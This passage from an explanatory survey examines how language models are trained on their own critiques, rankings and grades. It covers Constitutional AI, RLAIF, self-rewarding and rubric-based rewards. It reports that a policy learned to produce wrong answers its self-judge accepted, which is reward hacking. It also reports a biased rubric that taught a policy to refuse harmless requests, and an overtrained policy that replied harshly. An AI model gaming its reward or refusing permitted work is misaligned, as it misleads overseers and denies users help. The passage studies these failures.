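Another experiment by Song and colleagues comes closer. They compared models whose reinforcement learning had included self-critiques with models whose reinforcement learning had not, letting both criticise and revise their own answers for up to five rounds. On mathematics, the two improved about equally. Adding feedback modelling, which trains a model to imitate a stronger critic, made the improvement much larger, though it still levelled off after a few rounds. Crediting self-critiques through the revision was evidently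 not enough here, perhaps partly because of the noisy credit described above.

ReCrit's ablations change the reward but keep the stock messages, so they don't test whether a more informative critique would help. They do show that a policy can learn to repair its answers after a message with no useful content. The information needed for the repairs must then come from the policy, and a written critique isn't always necessary for the policy to use it.

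The evidence for self-review is a comparison with ordinary GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On 1,319 test questions, Qwen3-4B scored 77.8% with self-review and 76.2% without it, while OLMo-3-7B scored 74.2% with it and 71.4% without. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and Amin and Yildirim give one result for each model and method. They suggest that self-review helps more when a model knows less mathematics. OLMo also fails more often, so it probably wrote more reviews.

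Even if the gains are real, the review may not have caused them. The self-review runs also included the memory, the second attempts and the imitation of successful answers, and the comparison runs had none of these. After three failures, three more attempts will sometimes succeed by luck, and imitating those successes could improve the policy without any review. A run with only the extra attempts and the imitation would show how much of the gain remains without the review and the memory.

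## Constitutional AI and preference labels from a model

No program can check whether a reply is harmful the way it can check a maths answer, so developers usually pay people to make tens of thousands of comparisons between replies. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. They guided the models with a written constitution, which had 16 short principles for each of the method's two stages. In the supervised stage, a model criticises and revises its own answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, a model compares pairs of answers, and its choices become preference labels.

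### Critique, revision and imitation

The supervised stage starts with a model that Anthropic trained only on human comparisons of helpfulness, so it usually complies with harmful requests.

1. The helpful model answers a prompt designed to elicit harmful behaviour. Asked for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. An instruction based on a randomly drawn principle asks the model what is harmful about its answer. It writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
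3. A second instruction asks it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it now advises against the hacking.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 with newly drawn principles until it has written four revisions.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on all the revisions, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts, and a model generated the rest. Four revisions for each prompt make about 731,000 answers, and two answers to each of 135,296 ordinary prompts add about 271,000. Roughly 73% of the answers in the training data therefore came from the model critiquing and revising its own output. This stage has no reward, so the critiques affect training only through the text of the revisions.

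The helpful model evaluates its own output, but the revisions are used to train a different model, because training starts again from pretrained weights.

The critiques were often wrong. In one example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks, and the next critique describes it as perfect. The third critique is that the answer should have mentioned that theft is illegal, although it already had. The fourth is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although the prompt doesn't mention children. The first revision had already removed nearly all the harm, and the later ones changed little.

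Bai and colleagues tested whether critiques were necessary by having the model revise its responses without them, and scored the results with a preference model trained on human judgements of harm. Critiques improved the revisions of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. However, a caption in the paper says that critiqued revisions were always slightly better for large models, so the effect may be small rather than absent. The researchers kept the critiques because written reasons might make the process easier to inspect.

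This ablation compares revisions, not models trained on them, so it can't measure what the critiques contributed to the finished assistant. It also leaves much of the self-evaluation in place, because a model told to remove anything harmful in its revision must still work out what is harmful. The result is evidence that large models didn't need to write the assessment down before revising.

### Labels from a feedback model

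After the supervised stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. The researchers then give a second model, the feedback model, the conversation, one randomly drawn principle and the two answers marked A and B. A typical principle is to choose the answer that is less harmful and more like what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. The researchers read off the probabilities that the feedback model gives to "A" and "B", so it doesn't have to write anything, and rescale them to add up to 1.

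These probabilities are the harmlessness labels. The researchers trained one preference model on them and on human labels for helpfulness. They then used reinforcement learning to train the policy against the preference model's scores, starting from the model produced in the supervised stage.

The feedback model labelled all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons and people labelled all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, so the model supplied 57% of the labels overall.

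These are shares of labels, and the shares of the reward may differ. One preference model learned from both kinds of label, so its score for an answer to a harmful prompt can also reflect what people found helpful. To estimate how much of the reward on harmful prompts depends on labels from the AI model, researchers would have to train another preference model without those labels and compare the two sets of scores.

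Whether the 57% counts as self-evaluation depends on which model produced the labels. Anthropic has described the method as giving an AI system principles "against which it can evaluate its own outputs", which fits the supervised stage. In the reinforcement stage, however, Bai and colleagues usually took the labels from a pretrained model, which they call independent of the assistant. In a variant where the labelling model reasoned before choosing, they used the helpful model from the first stage because it wrote better reasoning.

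| What counts as "self" | Pretrained labeller | Helpful labeller that reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Only the current policy | 0% | 0% |
| The policy and its earlier versions | 57% if the policy was trained from the labeller's weights, otherwise 0% | 0% |
| Any closely related model | 57% | 57% |

On the strictest reading, the share is zero in both columns, because the policy never labels a pair. Unlike the pretrained model, the helpful model isn't an ancestor of the policy, but the policy learned to write by imitating its revisions, so the two may well share habits.

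### Soft labels and clamping

A label of 0.75 for answer A contains more information than a bare choice of A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with the usual loss, we can work out what the preference model learns from it. If $p$ is the label and $\Delta$ is the score of A minus the score of B, the loss on that pair is

$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta),$$

and it is smallest when $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A label of 0.75 pulls the scores towards a gap of 1.1 points, and a label of 0.99 towards a gap of 4.6. With a label of exactly 1, a larger gap always lowers the loss. Soft labels gave Bai and colleagues much better results than hard ones, probably because the pretrained model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated: answers it favoured at 75% were the better ones about 75% of the time.

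Reasoning before choosing made the labeller more accurate but less well calibrated. The reasoning typically ended by naming an option, and the labeller then gave that option a probability close to 1. Without clamping, policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers got slightly better behaviour by clamping the labels to between 20% and 80%, and better still by clamping them to between 40% and 60%. A 60% label corresponds to a score gap of only 0.4 points.

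Clamping also discards information, since 99% and 61% both become 60%. It preserves which answer the labeller chose but limits how much that choice can affect the reward. Human labels presumably had no such limit, in which case the model had less than 57% of the influence on the reward, although it supplied 57% of the labels in this variant.

### Results and overtraining

Crowdworkers compared the finished assistants in open-ended conversations. They found the constitutional assistant more harmless than one trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harm. The constitutional assistant rarely gave evasive replies.

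However, the comparison favours the constitutional policy in two ways. The workers had instructions to prefer an explanation to an evasive refusal if both were harmless. The earlier workers, whose labels had trained the rival policy, had picked the more harmless answer, and Bai and colleagues think this taught that policy to be evasive. The two policies also started reinforcement learning from different models, one from the supervised stage and the other only pretrained. The difference between the policies therefore doesn't isolate the effect of replacing human labels with a model's.

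When trained for too long, the constitutional policy responded harshly to people who sent harmful prompts and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it rejected the idea and then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were. Presumably the preference model had learned to associate caring language with harmlessness, and the policy then overused it. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and drawing from 16 principles instead of one both seemed to help, though the researchers judged this by reading samples.

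### Comparing model labels with human ones

A fairer test of the labels would change only the labeller and keep the policy and procedure the same. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran this test in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is the general name for constitutional AI's second stage.

The policy was PaLM 2 XS, a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family, and the labeller was the much larger PaLM 2 L. The labeller reasoned about two answers and then gave probabilities for "1" and "2". It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results to offset its bias towards one position. People then ranked the trained policies' outputs without seeing any labels.

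Model labels and human labels worked about equally well for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue. People preferred the policy trained on model labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for dialogue. In a third task, people rated 88% of replies from the policy trained on model labels harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the starting policy. Combining human and model labels did not improve on human labels alone.

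The labeller in these experiments is a larger relative of the policy. Two further experiments bring it closer to self-evaluation. In one, an instruction-tuned copy of PaLM 2 XS labels the pairs, so the labeller is the same size as the policy. In the other, which Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, there are no pairs and no preference model. The labeller rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is based on the average rating, weighted by probability:

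$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x).$$

If the labeller gives a probability of 20% to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is 7.1. The researchers rescale the scores to between −1 and 1 and use them as the reward.

The table shows how often people preferred each trained policy to its starting point.

| Source of the reward | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, preference model | 73% | 64% |
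| PaLM 2 L labels, preference model | 71% | 63% |
| PaLM 2 XS labels, preference model | 68% | Not tested |
| PaLM 2 XS ratings used directly | 74% | 66% |

For dialogue, the labelling model was the same checkpoint as the policy at the start of training. This is self-evaluation by a snapshot, and it determines the whole reward except for any penalty for drifting from the starting model. For summaries, the labelling model and the policy were closely related but not identical, because the policy had also been fine-tuned on Reddit summaries.

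People also preferred summaries from the policy trained on direct ratings 60% of the time over those from the policy trained with the same-size labeller's preference model. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a preference model is an imperfect copy of the labeller, and partly because it learned from the starting policy's answers and becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them. With direct ratings, the labeller reads the new answers itself.

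### Why a poor labeller can still help

On summary pairs where the human labellers had been confident, the same-size labeller agreed with them 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L and 50% for guessing. Surprisingly, the policy trained on its labels still beat its starting point 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on PaLM 2 L's labels, and the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.07$).

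Averaging is one possible explanation. Suppose people prefer answer A with probability $q$, and the labeller draws a preference from the same distribution but flips it at random with probability $\varepsilon$. It then prefers A with probability

$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,q.$$

If $q$ is 80% and the labeller flips 30% of its choices, it prefers A 62% of the time. The preference model learns a smaller gap between the answers but still scores the right one higher. With enough pairs, these random errors mostly cancel out. Showing each pair in both orders mostly cancels position bias, which was worst in small labellers.

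More labels don't cancel a systematic error. If the labeller prefers longer summaries regardless of their content, more labels only teach the preference model to reward length more reliably. The policy trained on human labels and the one trained on PaLM 2 L labels both wrote longer summaries than the starting policy, but both still outperformed it after a correction for length.

The direct-rating result for dialogue shows that people can prefer a model's replies after it trains against its own frozen ratings. The starting policy is a weak comparison, though, because it received no reinforcement learning. A run with the same ratings shuffled among the answers would show how much of the gain came from the content of the ratings. Lee and colleagues have some evidence that content matters in the version with a preference model. They compared two policies that differed only in how well their labels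 matched human preferences, and the one with better labels won significantly more often. They caution that two policies aren't enough to settle the question.

### The stronger-labeller objection

If a small model improves after a large one labels its answers, the large model may have passed on some of its ability. In that case, developers could get the same benefit by training the small model to imitate answers written by the large one. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that this accounts for nearly all the gains in popular open models of the time.

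Those models usually learned first from answers written by GPT-3.5 and then from preferences labelled by GPT-4, a stronger model. Sharma and colleagues separated the two roles, calling the model that writes example answers the teacher and the model that picks between answers the critic. They trained several base models on the same set of user prompts:

- *Weak teacher, strong critic.* Instruction tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the rest. This beat instruction tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts, generally by more than 10 percentage points in win rate.
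- *Strong teacher, no critic.* Instruction tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. This matched or beat the first recipe for every base model.
- *Strong teacher, strong critic.* The first recipe with GPT-4 as the teacher too. The preference stage now added little or nothing.

They found the same pattern with Anthropic's Claude as the strong model. Part of the explanation may be that preference training can only favor answers that are in the data, so if a weak policy never writes a very good answer, no critic can reward one. A strong teacher supplies such answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which the teacher's choices rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. There, preference training improves the student, but imitating the teacher works better.

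The base model also mattered. Llama 7B gained little from GPT-4's feedback, reaching a win rate of 45.0% with its own preference pairs and 47.6% with those built for Mistral 7B. Mistral reached 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's, so better pairs couldn't explain most of the difference between the models.

GPT-4 also judged the final comparisons when it was the teacher or critic, which weakens this evidence. *Preference Leakage* found that a judge can favour models trained on its own text, which would raise the scores of the models that imitated GPT-4. But preference training also had an advantage, because it used the evaluator's own preferences, gathered with the same prompt. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

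The objection applies fully when a large model labels for a small policy, as with PaLM 2 L and PaLM 2 XS. It can't be the whole explanation when the labeller and the starting policy are the same checkpoint, because there is no stronger model whose ability could pass to the policy. The same-size result on summaries is harder to interpret. The policy had learned to summarise from Reddit users, and people preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the users' own 79% of the time. The users' summaries were therefore weak training examples, and an instruction-tuned model the same size as the policy could plausibly judge summaries better than the users did.

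Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to AI feedback. People find it easier to choose between answers than to write good ones, so human preferences can contain information that human demonstrations lack. Having a language model write an answer, however, often costs less than having it compare two. They also expect AI feedback to work if the labels are good and the policy's answers are varied enough to include some excellent ones.

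A method moves further from self-evaluation when a stronger model does the labelling, even if the method's name stays the same. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained models ranging in size from GPT-2-medium to Llama-2-7B. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled every comparison, so the policy produced none of the labels. The preference models usually started from the same base model as the policy, but they learned from GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices.

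### When the principles change the labels

The model's labels also depend on how the principle in its prompt is worded. Williams replaced broad principles with separate ones such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness, and trained a preference model for each. Crowdworkers preferred, by a large margin, the Llama model trained on the combined scores to one trained in the constitutional style. Splitting the principles also revealed a flaw in the human preferences he used to set their weights. Avoiding sycophancy, or flattery, was the only principle with a negative weight, which indicates that people had tended to prefer the more sycophantic answers.

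Such written criteria have since become more important. According to Lambert, developers now use lists of criteria, called rubrics, to produce rewards for reinforcement learning in areas without checkable answers.

In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of subtly biased rubrics. They changed only the rubric, keeping the same judge, Qwen3-14B, and the same pairs of answers. The biased rubrics passed a standard check comparing the judge's choices with human labels on a benchmark, but on other data the judge agreed with people less often. The researchers then trained policies by DPO on the labels from each rubric, and another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the policies' answers. The policy results below are for Llama-3-8B.

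| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with people on the benchmark, original → biased rubric | 72.8% → 73.2% | 67.4% → 69.1% |
| Judge's agreement on other data, original → biased rubric | 61.9% → 52.4% | 69.8% → 62.7% |
| Win rate of the policy trained with the biased rubric on other data | 40.2% | 41.7% |

A win rate of 50% would mean the bias had no effect on the comparison. In one example, a biased rubric gave more weight to brevity, and the policy trained on its labels gave one-word answers to questions that needed a short explanation. In another, the rubric rated refusal as the safest choice, and the policy began refusing harmless requests.

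The policies did worse even when both training and testing used only benchmark data, winning 43.1% of comparisons for helpfulness and 33.7% for harmlessness. The judge had agreed with people slightly more often on that data, so its errors must have had a larger effect than expected from their number. A judge can become more accurate on some pairs and less accurate on others, and its errors on those others can all push the policy in the same direction.

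This is fairly good causal evidence, because the biased and original runs differed only in their labels. It doesn't test self-evaluation directly, since Qwen3-14B was not the policy. But a policy labelling its own answers would also need a principle or rubric, and there is no obvious reason its labels would be less sensitive to the wording. Having three different judges vote recovered at most 3.7 points of the lost accuracy, so the problem doesn't depend much on which model is the judge.

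### Claude's part in its own training

Anthropic's public statements show that Claude still helps produce its own training data, but not how much of the reward depends on Claude. Anthropic's earlier post, *Claude's Constitution*, describes using the principles in both stages of the 2022 method. In the first, the model criticises and revises its own responses. In the second, AI feedback replaces human feedback in choosing the more harmless output.

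In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its old list of principles with a new constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) says that it plays a "crucial role" in training and lists several Claude models among its authors. Contributing to the constitution gives earlier models some influence over later ones, because a labeller's choices depend on the text it applies. This isn't self-evaluation, since the contributing models don't assess any particular output.

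Anthropic's accompanying post, *Claude's new constitution*, adds that Claude uses the constitution to construct several kinds of synthetic training data for future versions, including conversations, responses that fit its values and "rankings of possible responses". Rankings can become preference labels, as in the 2022 method, so self-evaluation may well contribute to the reward.

We can't calculate the share of the reward that depends on self-evaluation from that description, because it doesn't give the number of rankings, the proportion of labels that come from people or from tests, how a ranking reaches the reward, or which model does the ranking. If an earlier Claude ranks the answers of a new model trained from its weights, the ranking is self-evaluation by an earlier snapshot. If the new model comes from a separate pretraining run, the two models may have little in common beyond their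 developer and name.

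## Using the model's own verdict as its reward

A self-rewarding model writes several answers, grades them, learns from the grades, and repeats the process with its updated weights. In constitutional AI, the model that labels the answers is usually separate from the one being trained.

### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, began with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, and two small datasets drawn from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The first dataset had 3,200 prompts with good human answers. The second had 1,630 examples of grading, each with an answer, a short justification and a score out of five. A fine-tuned model wrote the justifications and scores, and the researchers kept those that put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. The procedure has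 six steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model on both datasets.
2. Have a separate, fixed model (Llama 2-Chat 70B) write new prompts in the style of the human ones.
3. Have the current model write four answers to each prompt.
4. Have the same model grade each answer three times, and average the scores. The grading instructions offer one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
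5. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drop the prompt if their scores are equal.
6. Train the model on these pairs with DPO, then return to step 2.

Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is just the supervised training in step 1. Only the second and third models learned from the model's own grades, on 3,964 and 6,942 preference pairs. The model labelled every pair in those two rounds, so self-evaluation's nominal share of the preference labels was 100%. Each round's grades came from the model as it stood when that round began.

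| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school maths) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The model became better at answering and slightly better at judging. A model fine-tuned only on the human answers agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. Adding the grading examples raised this by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-training added another 3.0, so most of the judge's skill came from data that people had ranked.

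The grading instructions mattered too. When the researchers gave the model with no grading examples a multiple-choice version of the five-point scale, its agreement with people fell from 65.1% to 26.6%. That is far worse than guessing, presumably because ties counted as disagreements.

Answers more than doubled in length, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so the win rates probably overstate the improvement. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and their preferences followed the same trend. The gains were smallest in mathematics and reasoning. They conclude that the method mainly improves how a model uses its existing knowledge, and suggest that the seed prompts contained too little reasoning.

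They expect the improvement to level off in realistic settings, and they ran the procedure only once, with one base model. They also didn't train a model on the same pairs with random labels, so we can't tell how much of the gain depended on the content of the grades.

### Training the judge as well

Yuan and colleagues' method trains the judge only indirectly, because every training pair consists of two answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes the levelling-off to this and adds training for the judge. The researchers used a much smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and first fine-tuned it on the grading examples from the earlier work. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to every prompt and graded each answer eleven times.

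As before, the researchers used the scores to form pairs of answers. For each prompt, they then took the answer whose eleven scores varied most and had the model compare its own written judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders. The best and worst judgements formed a second kind of preference pair, and the researchers used DPO to train the model on both kinds. They trained the model as a judge this way in the first two of four rounds.

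To control answer length, they also chose as the preferred answer the shortest of those that scored close to the best, and as the rejected answer the longest of those that scored near the bottom.

The results below are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length. The rows for ordinary self-rewarding include the same length control.

| | Win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
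| Before self-training | 25.5% | 1,943 |
| Ordinary self-rewarding, four rounds | 35.5% | 2,005 |
| With judge training, four rounds | 39.4% | 2,003 |

This is better evidence for self-rewarding than the original experiment, because win rates rose by ten points while response length hardly changed. Training the judge as well added about four more points. Each win rate was measured on 805 prompts and has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, so the extra gain is plausible but not certain. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts, the final scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without, and their confidence intervals overlap.

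Whether the judge improved is less clear. The researchers had each model pick the best and worst of seven answers, then checked whether GPT-4 agreed with the order. After two rounds, agreement was 61.6% with judge training and 54.9% without, but after four rounds the figures were nearly equal, at 64.5% and 64.4%. Judge training may still have helped, since better labels in the early rounds would improve every later model. But the judges weren't very accurate, since GPT-4 agreed with them less than two thirds of the time on pairs they had chosen for their difference in quality.

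For the first round, the researchers also tried selecting answers with Starling-RM-34B, a separate preference model about four times the size of the policy, instead of the self-judge. The win rate after that round was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% with the self-judge. The researchers suggest that Starling favours long answers. If so, the comparison reflects that bias and is weak evidence about whether a policy should judge its own work.

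Judge training had to stop early because the model became badly biased towards the judgement with the higher score when comparing judgements. It preferred that judgement 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round. The average score it gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to separate good answers from very good ones.

In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeated the self-rewarding procedure with Mistral-7B and compared the model's written grades with the preferences implied by DPO's log-ratio reward. The two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about what chance would produce.

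The disagreement was just as common on pairs from the round the model had just completed. Zhou and colleagues point out that the implied preference usually matches the old labels on these pairs, so the new model's written grades must have contradicted about half of the labels it had just learned. Either the old grades or the new ones were wrong. Their method trains the two kinds of preference to agree and uses only the pairs where they agree. They report a 14% improvement in length-controlled win rate, but both preferences can still be wrong when they agree.

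### When judging is easier than answering

The best argument for self-judging is that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. In Countdown, there are up to 7,680 ways to combine four numbers (24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 placements of brackets), but checking a proposed solution takes only three operations. Similarly, an integral may take a clever trick to find, but it can be checked by differentiating.

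A judge doesn't even have to be more accurate than the policy to be useful. Suppose the policy gets a fraction $a$ of its answers right, and the judge accepts a fraction $t$ of the right answers and $f$ of the wrong ones. If we keep only the accepted answers, accuracy rises by

$$\frac{at}{at + (1-a)f} - a = \frac{a(1-a)(t-f)}{at + (1-a)f}.$$

This is positive whenever $t$ is greater than $f$. Gupta and Joshi summarise a judge by the difference, $J = t - f$. Suppose a policy is right 90% of the time, and a judge accepts 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are correct only 76% of the time, less often than the policy's answers, yet 92% of the answers it accepts are correct, two points above the policy's own accuracy.

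The condition applies to the policy's own answers, where a self-judge is most likely to fail. If the model wrongly treats a 25% rise and a 25% cut as cancelling out, it may accept £80 as the coat's price more often than the correct £75. Then $f$ is greater than $t$ on that question, and selection makes the policy worse.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) measures the gain from having a model verify its own answers. The table shows this gain, rescaled, for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K, with two ways of asking for the verdict.

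| Parameters | Multiple-choice verdict | Score after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.6% | 0.0% |
| 1.8 billion | +2.4% | +1.0% |
| 4 billion | +4.6% | +2.1% |
| 7 billion | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| 14 billion | −6.1% | +1.7% |
| 32 billion | −2.3% | +1.8% |
| 72 billion | +4.6% | +2.5% |

The smallest model gained nothing from checking its own work. Each larger model gained a little from written reasoning, while the multiple-choice verdict produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. The multiple-choice verdict made the selected answers worse at 14 billion parameters, so a developer who had tested it on the 7-billion-parameter model before moving up to that size would have been training on harmful verdicts. Size doesn't fully explain the results, because the 0.5-billion-parameter model from the next generation, Qwen-2, gained 3.0% with the multiple-choice verdict.

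These figures measure the gap before any self-training. Training changes $a$ and can also change $t$ and $f$, because the policy learns to write whatever the judge accepts.

### Countdown and integration

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) tested their self-judging method, RLSR, on tasks where a program can also check the answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO and used a frozen copy of the model as the judge. The judge was given the question and the final answer but not the reasoning, so a confident explanation couldn't influence its verdict. The reward was the judge's verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

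The Countdown experiments compared four wordings of the judge's instructions. With the three less explicit wordings, the policy eventually found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the judge's grades diverged from the program's. With the most explicit wording, this did not happen, and accuracy rose by about 20% over the baseline, much as it did when a program supplied the reward.

Replacing the self-judge with a program that checked answers perfectly therefore made little difference, which is about as good a result as the method could have. But the researchers had repeatedly reworded the judge's prompt so that it would accept fewer wrong answers, and they needed the program to count them. On a task with no such program, it would be much harder to tell how the fourth wording compared with the other three. He et al., who also used a self-judge on Countdown, found that one wording worked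 and another failed.

On a set of simple integrals, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones. Some of the accepted answers counted as wrong were actually right, but in a format the checking program couldn't read. The policy still improved, and we can see why from the formula. The untrained policy was right 54% of the time once the researchers allowed for formatting, so about 91% of the answers the judge accepted would be right. On harder problems that the policy solves only 10% of the time, the same judge would accept as many wrong answers as right ones.

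In the most ambitious experiment, the model also wrote its own practice problems, 9,000 variants of integrals. It was tested on the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. Accuracy rose by 8 points to 43%, just above GPT-4o's 42%, and then levelled off. The exam has only 20 problems, so a gain of 8 points is fewer than two problems.

Simonds and colleagues think the unchanging judge caused the plateau. An earlier project, *LADDER* (2025), gives this some support. It generated practice problems in the same way but checked them numerically. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 73% on the same exam, and 90% after further reinforcement learning on variants of the test questions it had failed. But the two projects may have started from different models, so we can't attribute the whole 30-point difference to the judge.

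In another run by Simonds and colleagues, GPT-4o was the judge and the policy's score rose from 50% to 67%. GPT-4o itself scored only 42% on the exam, so a judge can evidently train a policy that outperforms it. This run also used a stronger policy, a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning. Because both the policy and the judge changed, we can't tell whether GPT-4o was a better judge than the policy would have been.

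### Comparisons and rubrics for open-ended answers

A summary or a story has no correct answer to check against, and scoring it out of five leaves many ties. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng et al., 2025) has the policy compare its own answers instead. Qwen3-8B writes four answers to a prompt and judges each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward is its share of the wins. To limit the advantage of long answers, *SERL* counts a comparison only if the two answers are within about 20% of each other in length, and it gives a shorter winner more reward.

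The judge uses the policy's current weights but has its own reward. Each verdict earns +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking of the four answers and −1 if it contradicts it. If 20 of the 24 verdicts agree, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of about +0.45 and gives the other 4 −2.24 each, so the judge quickly learns to stop contradicting itself. This reward measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a judge that always preferred the answer with more bullet points would earn +1 on every verdict.

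Ou and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and measured the length-adjusted win rate on the same general test prompts as before.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 52.4% |
| Full method | 59.9% |
| No reward for the judge | 54.5% |
| No reward for the answers | 51.5% |
| All comparisons in the same order | 54.0% |

Rewarding only the judging didn't improve the answers, and rewarding only the answers improved them by just two points. Rewarding both improved them by 7.5 points, so consistent judging seems to have made the reward for answers more useful, at least over the few dozen steps of training. When the order of the answers wasn't changed, the judge began to favour whichever came second.

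For summaries, the researchers also replaced the self-judge with ROUGE-L, a formula that scores a summary by how closely its wording matches a reference. The policy trained on its own verdicts won about 99% of comparisons against the one trained on ROUGE-L, as judged by GPT-4o. Its summaries averaged 1,190 units in length, against 248 for the ROUGE-L policy. An external check can be a bad reward if it measures the wrong thing, and the experiment does not show how the self-judge compares with an independent model that reads the summaries.

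Written criteria give the judge an easier job. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from OpenAI in which each prompt comes with its own list of criteria from physicians. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and there are about 11 per prompt. The reward is

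$$S = \frac{\text{points for the criteria met}}{\text{total of all positive points}},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Some criteria have negative points. If an answer meets a criterion worth 5, misses one worth 3 and also meets one worth −4, it scores $(5-4)/8$, or 0.125.

Every number in this reward depends on the policy's verdicts, so self-evaluation has a nominal share of 100%. But the physicians decided what counts as good, so the policy has much less discretion than if it were asked for a general score out of five. This setup is closer to having a policy compare its answer with a reference.

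Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of the easier prompts and tested it on 1,000 harder ones, with GPT-4.1 grading the test.

| Judge during training | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 14.7% |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 44.6% |
| Current policy, usual sampling temperature for grading (0.6) | 48.6% |
| Current policy, same temperature as for answering (1.0) | 50.0% |

Ye and colleagues treat the frozen judge as the baseline and the current policy as self-rewarding. Both are self-evaluation by the definition used here, because the frozen judge is a snapshot of the policy. The comparison therefore measures the effect of updating the judge, which added four or five points. Most of the gain, about 30 points, came with the frozen judge. None of these runs used an outside model as the judge, so they can't show whether the policy's verdicts were better or worse than an outside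 model's would have been.

The judge may not have improved enough to explain those four or five points. After training with the frozen judge, the policy's agreement with physicians on whether answers met the criteria rose from 0.670 to 0.675 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. The training and test prompts also come from one benchmark with one style of criteria. Longer answers tend to meet more criteria, and the trained model's answers became longer and less clear even as its score rose.

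Using the policy as its own judge also saved hardware and time. The frozen judge needed 32 extra GPUs, doubling the total, yet self-judging still cut the time per training step by 25% to 35%. These savings might persuade a developer to use self-judging even if its verdicts were no better.

### What developers disclose

According to Ye and colleagues, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used rubrics of this kind to train its large model Kimi K2, with a "Self-Critique Rubric Reward" that compares answers in pairs against a limited set of rubrics. Ye and colleagues instead scored each answer separately, against many criteria specific to the prompt, partly because they expected this to be harder to exploit.

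Knowing that a developer uses such a reward isn't enough to calculate its share. We would also need the proportion of training prompts that use it, its weight on prompts that also have other rewards, and the schedule for updating the judge, and these would give us only the nominal share.

In the final stage of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, the preferences of a related model, DeepSeek-V3, could influence the reward in at most 400 of the 1,700 steps (24%). Within those 400 steps, the share of the reward they could influence depends on the mix of general and checkable prompts.

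### Adding self-critique to an answer key

When a task has an answer key, self-evaluation can supplement it. In AudioRSI, Fan and colleagues add the critic's win rates to the rewards for correctness and format, which gives self-critique a nominal one-third share of the reward. The paper doesn't report the effective share, but we can estimate it.

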